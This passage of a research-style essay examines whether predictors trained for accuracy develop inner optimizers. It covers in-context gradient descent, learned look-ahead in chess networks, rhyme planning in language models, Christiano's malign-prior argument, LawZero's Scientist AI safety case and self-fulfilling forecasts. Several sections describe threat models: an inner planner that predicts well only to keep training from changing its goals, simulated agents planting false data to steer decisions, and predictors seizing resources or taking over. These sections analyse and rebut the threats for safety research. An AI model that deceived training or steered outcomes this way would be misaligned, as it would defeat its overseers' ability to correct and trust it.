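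Cohen and Hutter trace the "Attention Director" argument to Yudkowsky. It resembles the argument about consequentialists. According to this argument, a predictor needs a goal-directed part to decide what to compute, and that part would seize resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter focus on how this part would model the effects of its choices. It could use a narrow model, in which its choices affect only the current computation, or a wide one, in which they also affect a computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world. Both models fit everything that happened in training, but the narrow one is simpler.

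Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model adds complexity even to a predictor of humans, which already needs a detailed model of Earth, computers included. That existing model covers only what the computer actually does. To choose between actions, the goal-directed part also needs to represent what would happen if it acted differently, which requires connecting those hypothetical actions to a machine on Earth.

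The "Rational Subroutine" argument, also from Yudkowsky, is that anything able to simulate human planning contains a planner, which might start to plan for itself. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and that it outputs only a plan. For example, it could work out which emails would get a computer built without sending them. The imitation learner uses the plan to predict what a person would do.

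They answer three of the other arguments more briefly:

- **Simplicity of Optimality.** David Krueger suggested that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler description of someone's behaviour than "achieve X as a human would". Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever taken over the world just to make sure of achieving X, so the data would rule this description out.
- **Character Destiny.** In a story by Gwern Branwen, an AI comes to predict that it is a character who takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an accurate imitation of their stories wouldn't contain a working plan.
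- **Cartesian Demon.** Christiano worried that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings are producing its data and will insert harmful errors later. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick out our world from many others, and that a hypothesis that picks it out directly is simpler.

The last argument is that an inner planner might predict well only to protect its goals from being changed by training, a possibility Hubinger and colleagues raised for reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter point out that such a network would still need a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the planner's only useful job would be to approve that part's output. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so gradient descent should gradually repurpose the planner's weights to improve predictions. Cohen and Hutter are less confident that this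 would happen in networks that use the same weights for several purposes.

Several of these rebuttals depend on which hypotheses are simple for a network, and nobody can reliably measure that. The training data of modern language models also includes a great deal about how developers train and deploy them, which may make the wide model easier to learn than Cohen and Hutter assume. Their conclusion doesn't cover chatbots that were also trained with reinforcement learning. But their distinction between having an inner planner and having one with far-reaching goals is useful for interpreting the experiments.

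### A step of gradient descent inside an attention layer

The most precisely understood example involves a transformer's attention layers. For each earlier item in the input, an attention layer computes a *key* and a *value*. It compares the keys with a *query* from the current item, then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. In *linear* attention, the weight is just the dot product of the key and the query.

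von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one such layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose the input contains N examples of a rule y = wx, followed by a new x whose y the network must predict. A learner could start with w = 0 and reduce the average squared error on the examples:

L(w) = (1/2N) × the sum of (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

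With a step size of η, the first step of gradient descent changes w to (η/N) × the sum of yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the new x is then:

(η/N) × the sum of yᵢ(xᵢx)

This is also the output of a linear attention layer in which each xᵢ is a key, each yᵢ is a value, the new x is the query, and the layer multiplies the total by η/N.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the rule is y = 2x, and the new x is 3, so the right answer is 6. With η = 0.2, one step of gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1 and predicts 3. The attention layer multiplies the values 2 and 4 by weights of 3 and 6. The products add up to 30, and multiplying by 0.1 also gives 3. A second layer can take a second step, which moves the prediction to 4.5, and a third moves it to 5.25.

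This construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on randomly generated rules, with squared prediction error as the loss. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs larger than those in training. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched the hand-constructed ones. Networks with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent because they had also learned to transform the inputs in a way that speeds up the descent.

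*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains the single-layer result by proving that one step of gradient descent gives the lowest possible training loss for this type of layer and data.

Von Oswald and colleagues call their networks mesa-optimizers. The networks clearly meet the definition of learned learning, since they fit new rules while their weights stay frozen. It is less clear whether they meet the 2019 definition. The squared error is an objective we can write down, but the layer never calculates it or compares two values of w. For a single step, "gradient descent" and "a weighted sum of the examples" describe the same arithmetic. Describing the process as optimization is more informative when there are several layers, because each layer improves on the previous layer's answer.

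The inner objective is to fit the examples in the current input. It applies only to the current prediction, and the fitted rule disappears with the input. It can still differ from the outer objective, because fitting the examples better can make the prediction worse if the new item follows a different rule.

### Do language models learn this way?

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to next-token prediction. It proposes that a transformer builds a small temporary model of each sequence and improves it by gradient descent as more tokens arrive, although nobody designed it to do so.

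Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that real language models learn in context this way. They argue that even if some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent, it doesn't follow that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The small networks were trained only on sequences of examples followed by a question, which most text doesn't resemble.

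They also compared the hand-built weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the numbers in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's own matrices have far fewer values near zero. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that many different matrices produce the same result, which weakens this comparison as evidence that LLaMA works differently from the construction.

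Their argument about order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. This doesn't rule out every kind of gradient descent, since updating after each example would also depend on order. Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's learning from prompts with actual gradient descent on the same examples, and found that the two changed the model's outputs in different ways. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected their account to explain only part of what larger transformers do.

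### MesaNet, where engineers built the optimizer in

Engineers can also build an inner optimizer into a predictor deliberately. In *MESANET*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) designed a layer that finds the best fit to the text so far instead of taking one step toward it. The layer minimizes the squared error between stored values and the values it reconstructs from their keys, plus a penalty on large weights.

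In the example above, the best w with a penalty of 0.1 is 10/(5 + 0.1), or 1.96, so the layer predicts 5.88. With one input, this takes a single division. With many inputs, the layer has to solve a system of equations, using a standard iterative method called conjugate gradient. It can stop when the answer is accurate enough, so some passages take more steps than others.

At every size tested, up to a billion weights, MesaNets had lower perplexity than comparable recurrent networks and transformers. They were worse than transformers at recalling details from earlier in the text, and they needed more computation than other recurrent networks.

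MesaNet has an explicit inner objective and a procedure for minimizing it, so it comes closer to the 2019 definition than the trained attention layers do. It shows that inner optimization can improve the prediction of ordinary text, which is one of the conditions for training to favour it. But it is not evidence that training for prediction *produces* inner optimizers, because engineers wrote both the objective and the solver, and training only determines which keys and values the solver has to fit. As with the attention layers, the inner objective is limited to the text in the network's context.

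### Look-ahead in a network that predicts a search

The chess program Leela is a case closer to planning. Its network learned to predict how often a tree search visits each move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network considers future moves when it runs without the search program. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not.

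The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original one. When they did this in one of the middle layers for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, the odds of the correct first move fell by an amount that would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the numbers for any other square had much less effect, except for the square that had been altered in the puzzle and the first move's destination.

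They also found a connection that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Removing this connection, which is one of about 1.5 million attention values, could lower a probability of 50% to below 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could read the later move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy.

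Following one line of play is look-ahead but not necessarily search. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines, but Cruz (2025) did in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. In puzzles with an alternative line, disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found information in the network about moves up to seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns, although the signal for the seventh was weak.

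However, the look-ahead doesn't always determine the network's answer. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move, sometimes a forced checkmate, but the final output was a safer, worse move. The signs of look-ahead were still present. The training objective did not cause these errors, since the search that the network was trained to predict would have put about 93% of its visits on the right move. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to make it less cautious, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

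Leela's network comes closest to learned search among the predictors discussed so far whose optimization nobody built in. It represents future moves in more than one line of play and uses the results. But nobody has shown how it scores these lines, and its tendency toward cautious moves can override them.

Its inner objective, if it has one, is probably something like "find a line that is good for the player to move". This differs from predicting accurately, but finding good lines helps the network predict the tree search, which was also looking for good moves. The objective concerns events beyond the current prediction, but the network can't pursue it alone because it only outputs probabilities for one position and then starts again at the next. If someone plays the moves it predicts, the combined system steers the game toward a win and meets the definition of learned control. Cohen and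 Hutter's point about the planner applies here, since the network can work out a good line without playing it.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models act on their own predictions when they write, because each word they produce becomes part of the next input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", the model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

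Patterns of activity associated with the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, rather than only when it reached the last word. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model tended to write a different line ending in "habit". The "rabbit" pattern also contributed to the model's choice of the word "like", several words before the rhyme.

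They then added patterns for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended the line with the corresponding word, often changing the rest of the line to suit it. Adding the patterns worked only at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or their tools missed some plans.

This short plan influences what the model does, though it may not meet Bush and colleagues' requirement that a planner evaluate its plans. Two candidate words were active at once, but the model may have selected one through associations with carrots and the sound of "grab it" rather than by evaluating both. The result therefore fits very small-scale learned control better than learned search. The objective extends past the next word to the end of the line, but there is no sign that it lasts longer.

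Claude 3.5 Haiku also had further training after pretraining, so the poems alone can't show whether it learned to plan rhymes from being trained to predict text.

### Base models and models with further training

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *What's the plan?* by testing 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. For almost every model, they compared the *base* version, which has had only pretraining, with an *instruction-tuned* version, which developers had trained further to follow requests.

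To change a model's planned rhyme from one with "sick" to one with "pain", for example, they took first lines with each rhyme and calculated the average difference between the model's internal numbers at the ends of the two sets of lines. They then added a multiple of this difference at one position and let the model write the second line. In one case, a line that would have ended with "true joy will sing" ended instead with "bathed in a golden light".

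A model might write the same line as before and change only the last word. To check, the researchers removed the couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then had the models fill in the missing word. Without the first line, nothing indicated that the text was a poem. The models still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had led up to it.

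Answering questions gave similar results. If a question has the answer "an eye", steering the model toward "heart" makes it less likely to write "an" and more likely to write "a", before it reaches the noun. The researchers found this in all 23 models. In the models they examined closely, rhymes and answers relied on different parts of the network, which suggests separate mechanisms rather than one general planner.

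Base models, whose only outer objective is predictive accuracy, therefore plan ahead in this limited sense. But the effects were generally stronger in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. In two of the small base models, steering produced the intended rhyme much less often than the model normally rhymed. Maar and colleagues suggest that later training may improve planning, but instruction-tuned models also rhyme better, so later training may have improved their rhyming in general.

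Pretraining can teach planning because it rewards guessing which rhyme a human poet has in mind, even though it never rewards a word for making a later rhyme easier. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the poet is heading for "rabbit" and a 40% chance that it is "habit", and that the next word is "like" 30% of the time if the rhyme is "rabbit" but only 2% of the time if it is "habit". The best forecast for "like" is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 18.8%. If "like" comes next, the probability of "rabbit" rises to 0.18/0.188, or 96%.

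A model that makes these calculations is only predicting someone else's plan, but the same calculations serve as its own plan when it writes a poem by sampling from its predictions. If it samples "like", it becomes much more likely to continue toward "rabbit", although its training never rewarded it for reaching that word.

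## Predictors that contain no inner optimizer

A transformer can learn to plan a rhyme because its weights can encode many different computations. Training can optimize simpler predictors just as thoroughly, with the same log loss, but their parameters can't encode such a range of computations, so they will still only look up numbers or add them together.

### Counting, adding and averaging

Suppose a program predicts each letter of a text from the letter before it, and in the training text "u" followed "q" 98 times in 100. If the program gives "u" a probability of p and treats all other letters as a single alternative, its total loss on those 100 cases is:

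−98 ln p − 2 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this loss is −98/p + 2/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.98. The average loss there is 0.098 nats, compared with 0.149 for a forecast of 0.9. Choosing 0.98 is therefore optimization, although it can be done just by counting. Running the finished predictor only involves looking up a number in the row for "q".

The full table has 26 × 26 = 676 entries. More text can change the entries, but the result is still a lookup table. The class of models, meaning all the programs that training can choose from, contains no program that performs a search, so training cannot produce one, however strongly it rewards accuracy.

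The same is true of linear regression. Suppose we want to predict tomorrow's temperature from today's, and our records show 10° followed by 12°, 15° followed by 13°, and 20° followed by 20°. The straight line with the smallest total squared error is:

tomorrow = 3 + 0.8 × today

If the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width around this line, the same line also minimizes log loss. Training finds the numbers 3 and 0.8 by optimization, but the predictor doesn't optimize anything when it uses them. On a 25° day, it multiplies 25 by 0.8, adds 3 and gets 23°. With a thousand inputs, it would only compute a longer sum. The attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues studied also computed a weighted sum, but it worked out a new rule from the examples in each input, whereas the regression's rule stays the same after training.

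A third predictor does respond to experience. It starts by giving a probability of one-third to each of three hypotheses about a coin: that it lands heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After each toss, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of that result under that hypothesis, then rescales the three numbers to add up to 1. After two heads, the probabilities are 7%, 29% and 64%. Its next forecast for heads is the weighted average, 0.07 × 0.25 + 0.29 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.75, or 64%.

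This predictor meets the broad definition of learned learning because it infers which familiar situation it is in, as the two-climate forecaster did. But it performs the same few multiplications after every toss and averages over all three hypotheses instead of choosing one. It can't add a fourth hypothesis, and none of the three describes anything that could optimize.

### Regression that starts again for every question

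Whether a regression involves inner optimization can depend on when the fitting happens. Suppose a hospital has 20 measurements for each patient and wants to predict recovery times from at most three of them. There are 1,351 possible sets. A program could use sparse regression, which here means fitting a regression to each set, scoring it by its error plus a penalty for every measurement used, and keeping the set with the best score.

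If the program does this once, during training, the finished predictor is a weighted sum of up to three numbers. But the program could instead start again for every new patient, using only the records of similar patients. It would then compare 1,351 options against an explicit score each time it made a prediction, which is about 10 bits of selection. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* mentions sparse regression as something that might technically count as a search.

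The second version meets the 2019 requirements for search and a represented objective. However, engineers wrote both the search and the objective, as they did in MesaNet, so the optimizer didn't arise from training for accuracy.

### A chess predictor with no search in its code

A large network is harder to classify when its engineers did not build in a search but training might have produced one. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained such a network to predict the judgments of Stockfish 16, a top chess engine that does search. They took the positions from 10 million online games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds per legal move to estimate the chance of winning, which produced 15.3 billion estimates.

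The largest network has 270 million weights in 16 layers. Given a position and a legal move, it predicts which of 128 bands Stockfish's estimate of the move's value falls into. To play a game, a short program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted value. It reached an online rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the network's training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

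The player compares all the legal moves and picks the best, but this comparison happens outside the network, in readable code. The network evaluates one move at a time and doesn't receive its estimates for the others.

The network could still search inside its layers. Ruoss and colleagues note that transformers may learn to spread a repeated, search-like calculation across layers, so that a deeper network could look further ahead. They tested smaller networks that differed in depth but had the same number of weights. Those with 2 layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, those with 4 solved 40.5%, and those with 16 solved 81.3%, while 32 layers gave no further improvement. Either search or heuristics that need several layers could explain these results. Since Leela's network learned to look ahead without being programmed to, the absence of search in the code is weak evidence that the trained network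 doesn't search.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela team, describes the work of Ruoss and colleagues as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. On this description, Stockfish did much of the searching before training, when it produced the estimates used to train the network. The network could have learned anything from a compressed set of results to an approximation of the search itself.

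The player has a weakness we would expect from a predictor with no lasting plan. When it is winning easily, several moves may fall into the top band, and it has no record of why it chose its previous move. It can therefore switch between two winning strategies without completing either, and sometimes draws or even loses. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

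### Solomonoff induction: a predictor whose hypotheses can contain agents

Solomonoff induction does the same kind of averaging as the coin predictor, but over all possible computer programs instead of three hypotheses. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits. Solomonoff induction discards programs whose output contradicts the data, and its forecast is a weighted average of the rest. Suppose only two programs remain, a 100-bit one that predicts a 1 and a 103-bit one that predicts a 0. The first has eight times the weight of the second, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9, or about 89%.

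If some 1,000-bit program generates the data, this method's total loss is at most 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, however long the data go on. Theorists therefore treat it as ideal prediction. No real computer can carry it out, because it would have to run every program, including those that never finish.

The averaging itself involves no plans and no goals. But some of the programs simulate whole worlds, and agents could develop in those worlds. In 2016 Christiano argued that this makes the starting weights, or *prior*, malign. The argument has four steps:

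1. A short program can specify simple laws of physics that eventually produce intelligent life. Only the program's length reduces its weight, so billions of years of simulated history add nothing to the penalty.
2. The inhabitants might work out that people elsewhere make decisions using Solomonoff induction, and that a program simulating the inhabitants' own world is one of the hypotheses.
3. They could then write a copy of the data those people are seeing in some easily described place in their world. A program that runs their physics and reads that place would predict correctly and keep its weight.
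4. At an important moment, they could write something false that leads to a decision they want.

This matters only if such a program can compete with an honest one. An honest program also has to specify a set of physical laws and then the place where our data come from, such as a particular camera on a particular planet. The inhabitants can choose a place that is easy to describe and focus on predictors whose decisions are important.

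Suppose the laws take 500 bits in both cases, and locating our camera takes another 300. Locating the place the inhabitants chose takes only 50, but their program loses the equivalent of 150 more because they must divide their effort among many possible targets. The malign program then effectively needs 700 bits and the honest one 800, so the malign one has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. If locating the camera takes only 100 bits, the honest program has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight instead. I made up these figures, and nobody knows the real ones.

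The main reply, from Cohen and Hutter, is that a program that picks out our world directly should be shorter. This is plausible, but it depends on the same unknown bit counts as Christiano's argument.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a predictor called the Scientist AI, which would also favour short theories but would have limited computing power. They argue that encoding a hidden agenda in a theory takes extra bits, and that even 10 extra bits would divide the theory's prior weight by 1,024. They also argue that any computation spent on planning a takeover would leave less for accurate prediction.

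The first consideration doesn't really answer Christiano, because the agents in the argument develop their goals while the program runs, so no one has to write those goals into it. The second is stronger, because no practical predictor has enough compute to simulate the history of a universe to predict what a camera will record. This removes the threat for predictors with limited computation, at least in the form Christiano described, but doesn't affect the argument about ideal Solomonoff induction. Bengio and colleagues themselves say the problem needs more research.

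### What the weaker classes lose

Developers could avoid both learned search and simulated agents by using only model classes like letter tables and linear regression, but the predictions would be less accurate. A letter table ignores everything except the previous letter. Extending it to the previous ten letters would take 26¹⁰ rows (about 141 trillion), most of which would never come up in training. Even this table couldn't complete a proof or find a route across an unfamiliar city, because the relevant information would lie outside its ten letters or require a calculation it can't perform. As tasks become more varied, stored answers cover a smaller share of them.

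Chess gives a measure of how much search adds even to a strong network. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament in which some engines played both with and without a tree search:

| Engine | Rating without tree search | Rating with tree search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer | 2,299 | Not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | Not tested | 2,711 |

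For AlphaZero and Leela, the first column shows the version that evaluates positions with its value network alone. Leela's gap is 440 points. By the standard chess rating formula, a player rated 440 points below an opponent scores 1/(1 + 10^(440/400)) on average, or about 7% of the available points.

These networks may already contain some learned search, so the gap measures the value of adding explicit search, not the total value of search. A model class that couldn't represent any search would probably do even worse. But leaving out search doesn't always hurt performance. In tic-tac-toe, a lookup table can play as well as any search, and if tomorrow's temperature depended linearly on today's, nothing would beat the regression.

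### Restricting the task

Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping each system's task narrow, so that many services together provide the abilities of one general system. By the reasoning of their toy model, training on fewer tasks is less likely to produce an inner optimizer. They also expect inner optimizers to be less likely in tasks where modelling people doesn't help, which favours subjects like the weather over human conversation.

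Training on a narrow task reduces one incentive to learn search, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network contains no optimizer. Narrow tasks can still favour search. Search is useful in chess, which is a single game, and even one long maze could favour a general maze solver. The letter table came with a guarantee because models of its class can't search, but transformers may be able to, even when the training task is narrow.

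Restriction also depends on narrow systems being useful enough to replace general ones. They may be in science, because most investigations stay within one field. Bengio and colleagues cite protein structure prediction as the best-known success. They add that developers could train narrow predictors on the outputs of a more general one, which would give them some of its ability to generalize. But someone would first have to build the general predictor safely.

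### Writing the search by hand

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest giving the system a hand-written search algorithm and training the network only to supply the objective. Learning its own search would then improve the network's performance less. If the network is trained only to predict the outer objective, training also penalizes wrong predictions even when they would have led to good behaviour.

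Engineers can inspect and limit a hand-written search procedure, but the network inside the system may still do its own searching. The chess engine Leela has a hand-written tree search, and its network learned to look ahead anyway.

The method also doesn't guarantee that the learned objective is right in new situations, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. In the red-door mazes, for example, a network trained to predict rewards might predict one for anything red, and a hand-written search would then find the shortest route to a red object instead of the door. The method therefore assumes that the training data distinguish the intended objective from the alternatives.

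### Scientist AI: changing what training rewards

The Scientist AI keeps a powerful class of models and changes the data and the training objective. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the project. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, he launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build it. In January 2026, Goldman reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin".

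In the 2025 design, one component proposes theories that explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that follow from the prior and the data. The posterior gives every consistent question exactly one correct answer, so more computing power should bring the predictor closer to that answer. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of unlimited computation, so it is less informative about any system that developers could build.

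Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want to increase intelligence while limiting goal-directedness and affordances. On their account, ordinary log loss encodes no preference about what happens, but a loss that counts one outcome double does. For example, if it rains on 80% of days, counting rainy days double raises the forecast of rain that minimizes the loss from 80% to 89% (1.6/1.8).

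This is a good reason to call the outer objective neutral. It doesn't establish that the trained network is neutral too, since an inner objective can differ from the outer one. Fornasiere and colleagues recognize the gap. They expect a randomly initialized network to have no coherent goals, and the ideal posterior to have none either, but say that the difficulty is to keep training from introducing goals in between. They propose two main safeguards:

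- **Contextualization.** The training data separate "someone wrote that the Earth is flat" from "the Earth is flat". The predictor has to explain why people write what they write, and users ask it what is true, not what a person would say next.
- **Consequence invariance.** No training signal depends on what happens in the world as a result of the predictor's answers. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, and also rules out choosing between versions of the predictor by how well things went after their release.

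Neither safeguard removes search. In the current design, an "Explainer" proposes relevant statements, and the predictor evaluates them and averages over the results. A system that generates and assesses candidate explanations is arguably closer to learned search than a chess network is. The aim is a predictor with no preferences about the world, which is narrower than aiming for one with no inner optimization.

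### The 2026 safety case

In July 2026 LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which argues mathematically that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The paper considers a predictor behind a guardrail. The guardrail uses the predictor's own forecasts of harm to block any answer that would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. For example, raising the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% raises the log-odds by about 2.3, so a limit of 1 would block such an answer. To cause serious harm, the predictor would therefore have to underestimate harm, usually on many related questions.

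Their main result is a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band of predictors with similar loss, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training can raise that share at most 1,000-fold, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

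The inequality is simple algebra, so its usefulness depends on whether R and C are small. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, Bengio argues that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. For example, suppose a harmful plan requires 40 forecasts to be wrong, each in a particular direction. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all 40 fit the plan is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

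That calculation assumes independent errors. An inner optimizer with one goal could cause all 40 errors at once, so networks that make them might be much more common than the calculation suggests. In their discussion of inner optimizers, Bengio and colleagues reply that the false forecasts must still form a coordinated pattern, whatever the cause, and argue that such patterns are rare at every level of loss. They expect training to favour these patterns only by accident, because no training signal depends on consequences.

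The second part of the reply is more convincing than the first. Consequence invariance removes an obvious reason for training to select harmful predictors. But a pattern that is rare among possible sets of answers may not be rare among networks, and inductive bias could favour a compact inner optimizer even without any signal about consequences. Measuring C and R for real networks would help, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions, but nobody can yet estimate either factor reliably.

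The result also assumes that the posterior itself reflects the relevant dangers and that nobody has selected the data to steer the posterior. Contextualization is so far only a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. Training also has to start from random weights, because an existing language model might already have learned human-like goals.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor as a component. Bengio is already working on such agents. He told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics could be used to build an agent from the predictor while keeping the guarantees. Wiblin, the interviewer, notes that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice.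 They also think it might arrive too late to matter, since the leading AI systems are advancing quickly and are so expensive to match.

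## Whether a predictor steers the world is a separate question

LawZero's second safeguard keeps training signals from depending on the effects of a predictor's answers. It is needed because people act on forecasts, and their actions can change what happens. Any predictor can affect events this way, including a lookup table or a regression line, so a predictor can steer events without containing an inner optimizer.

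### A forecast that makes itself true

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), illustrated it with an invented run on a bank. Suppose a newspaper publishes p, its forecast of the probability that a bank will suffer a run. Worried readers withdraw their money, so the true probability depends on the forecast:

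q = 0.2 + 0.6p

The newspaper makes this forecast for many similar banks, counts the runs, and retrains its predictor to match the observed rate. If the first forecast is 0.1, runs happen at 26% of the banks, so the next forecast is 0.26. That raises the true probability to 0.356, and the following rounds give 0.414, 0.448 and so on. Each round reduces the forecast's distance from 0.5 by 40%. At 0.5 the forecast is accurate, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and retraining no longer changes it.

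Nothing in this process searches for 0.5. The predictor is a single stored number, and retraining only copies the latest frequency into it. But if someone changes the forecast to 0.9, retraining moves it to 0.74, then 0.644, and on toward 0.5. The newspaper, its readers and the banks therefore form an optimizing system in Flint's sense. The forecasts also make runs more common, since a forecast of 0 would have kept the risk at 20%.

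There can be more than one such resting point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank-run forecast that is accurate at 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the paper's formula, retraining from 55% moves the forecast down to 10%, while retraining from 65% moves it up to 90%. The starting forecast largely determines how many banks suffer runs, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

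Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose an app forecasts the chance of a traffic jam on a road. If the forecast is above 50%, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. Otherwise, they crowd onto it and cause a jam. No single forecast is accurate, and if the app always uses the latest outcome as its next forecast, the forecast alternates between 0% and 100% forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses a problem of this form to show why retraining can fail to settle.

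The app does better with smaller updates. If it moves its forecast only a tenth of the way toward each outcome, it ends up alternating between about 47% and 53%. Jams then happen on half the days, and no fixed forecast would have done much better over the same days. Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this result. It covers any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, as gradient descent's does under standard conditions. A random choice among the models such a method has produced is close to stable, meaning that no single model would have had a much lower loss on the resulting data. This holds however strongly predictions affect events.

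Very strong influence can also make forecasts grow without limit. In an example based on *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), a site predicts how long visitors will watch a video and promotes videos with high predictions. If the watch time is 2 minutes plus 1.5 times the forecast, retraining from a forecast of 0 gives 2, then 5, then 9.5 minutes. A penalty on large forecasts can stop this growth. If the penalty halves each new forecast, the forecast settles at 4 minutes, though people watch for 8. For a video with a base watch time of 1 minute instead of 2, the forecast settles at 2 minutes, so the forecasts still rank the videos by their underlying appeal.

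### The accurate forecast may not score best

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people react to them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match the outcomes they influence, if it may choose at random among several predictors. But Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can have the worst loss of all. The bank-run formula gives an example:

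| Published forecast | True probability of a run | Average squared error | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 | Infinite |
| 16.5% | 29.9% | 0.228 | 0.665 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 83.5% | 70.1% | 0.228 | 0.665 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 | Infinite |

The only accurate forecast, 50%, has the highest squared error of any forecast, because it makes runs as hard to predict as a coin toss. The forecasts with the best log loss are 16.5% and 83.5%, and both are wrong by about 13 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a forecaster that takes its own influence into account almost never gets its best score from an accurate forecast, unless that forecast is at the edge of the possible range.

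So the result of training depends on how training uses the score. Ordinary gradient descent treats each outcome as fixed and raises the probability of whatever happened. These updates cancel out only when the forecast equals the true frequency, so the newspaper's forecast goes to 50%. A reward learner that tries different forecasts and repeats the ones that scored well would move to 16.5% or 83.5% with the same log loss. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe the first method as having a "stop-gradient", meaning that the gradient leaves out the forecast's effect on the outcome.

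This limits the earlier argument that we can rewrite any prediction task as a reward task. The best forecast stays the same after the rewriting only if forecasts don't affect events. If they do, the form of the feedback can determine whether training favours accuracy or influence.

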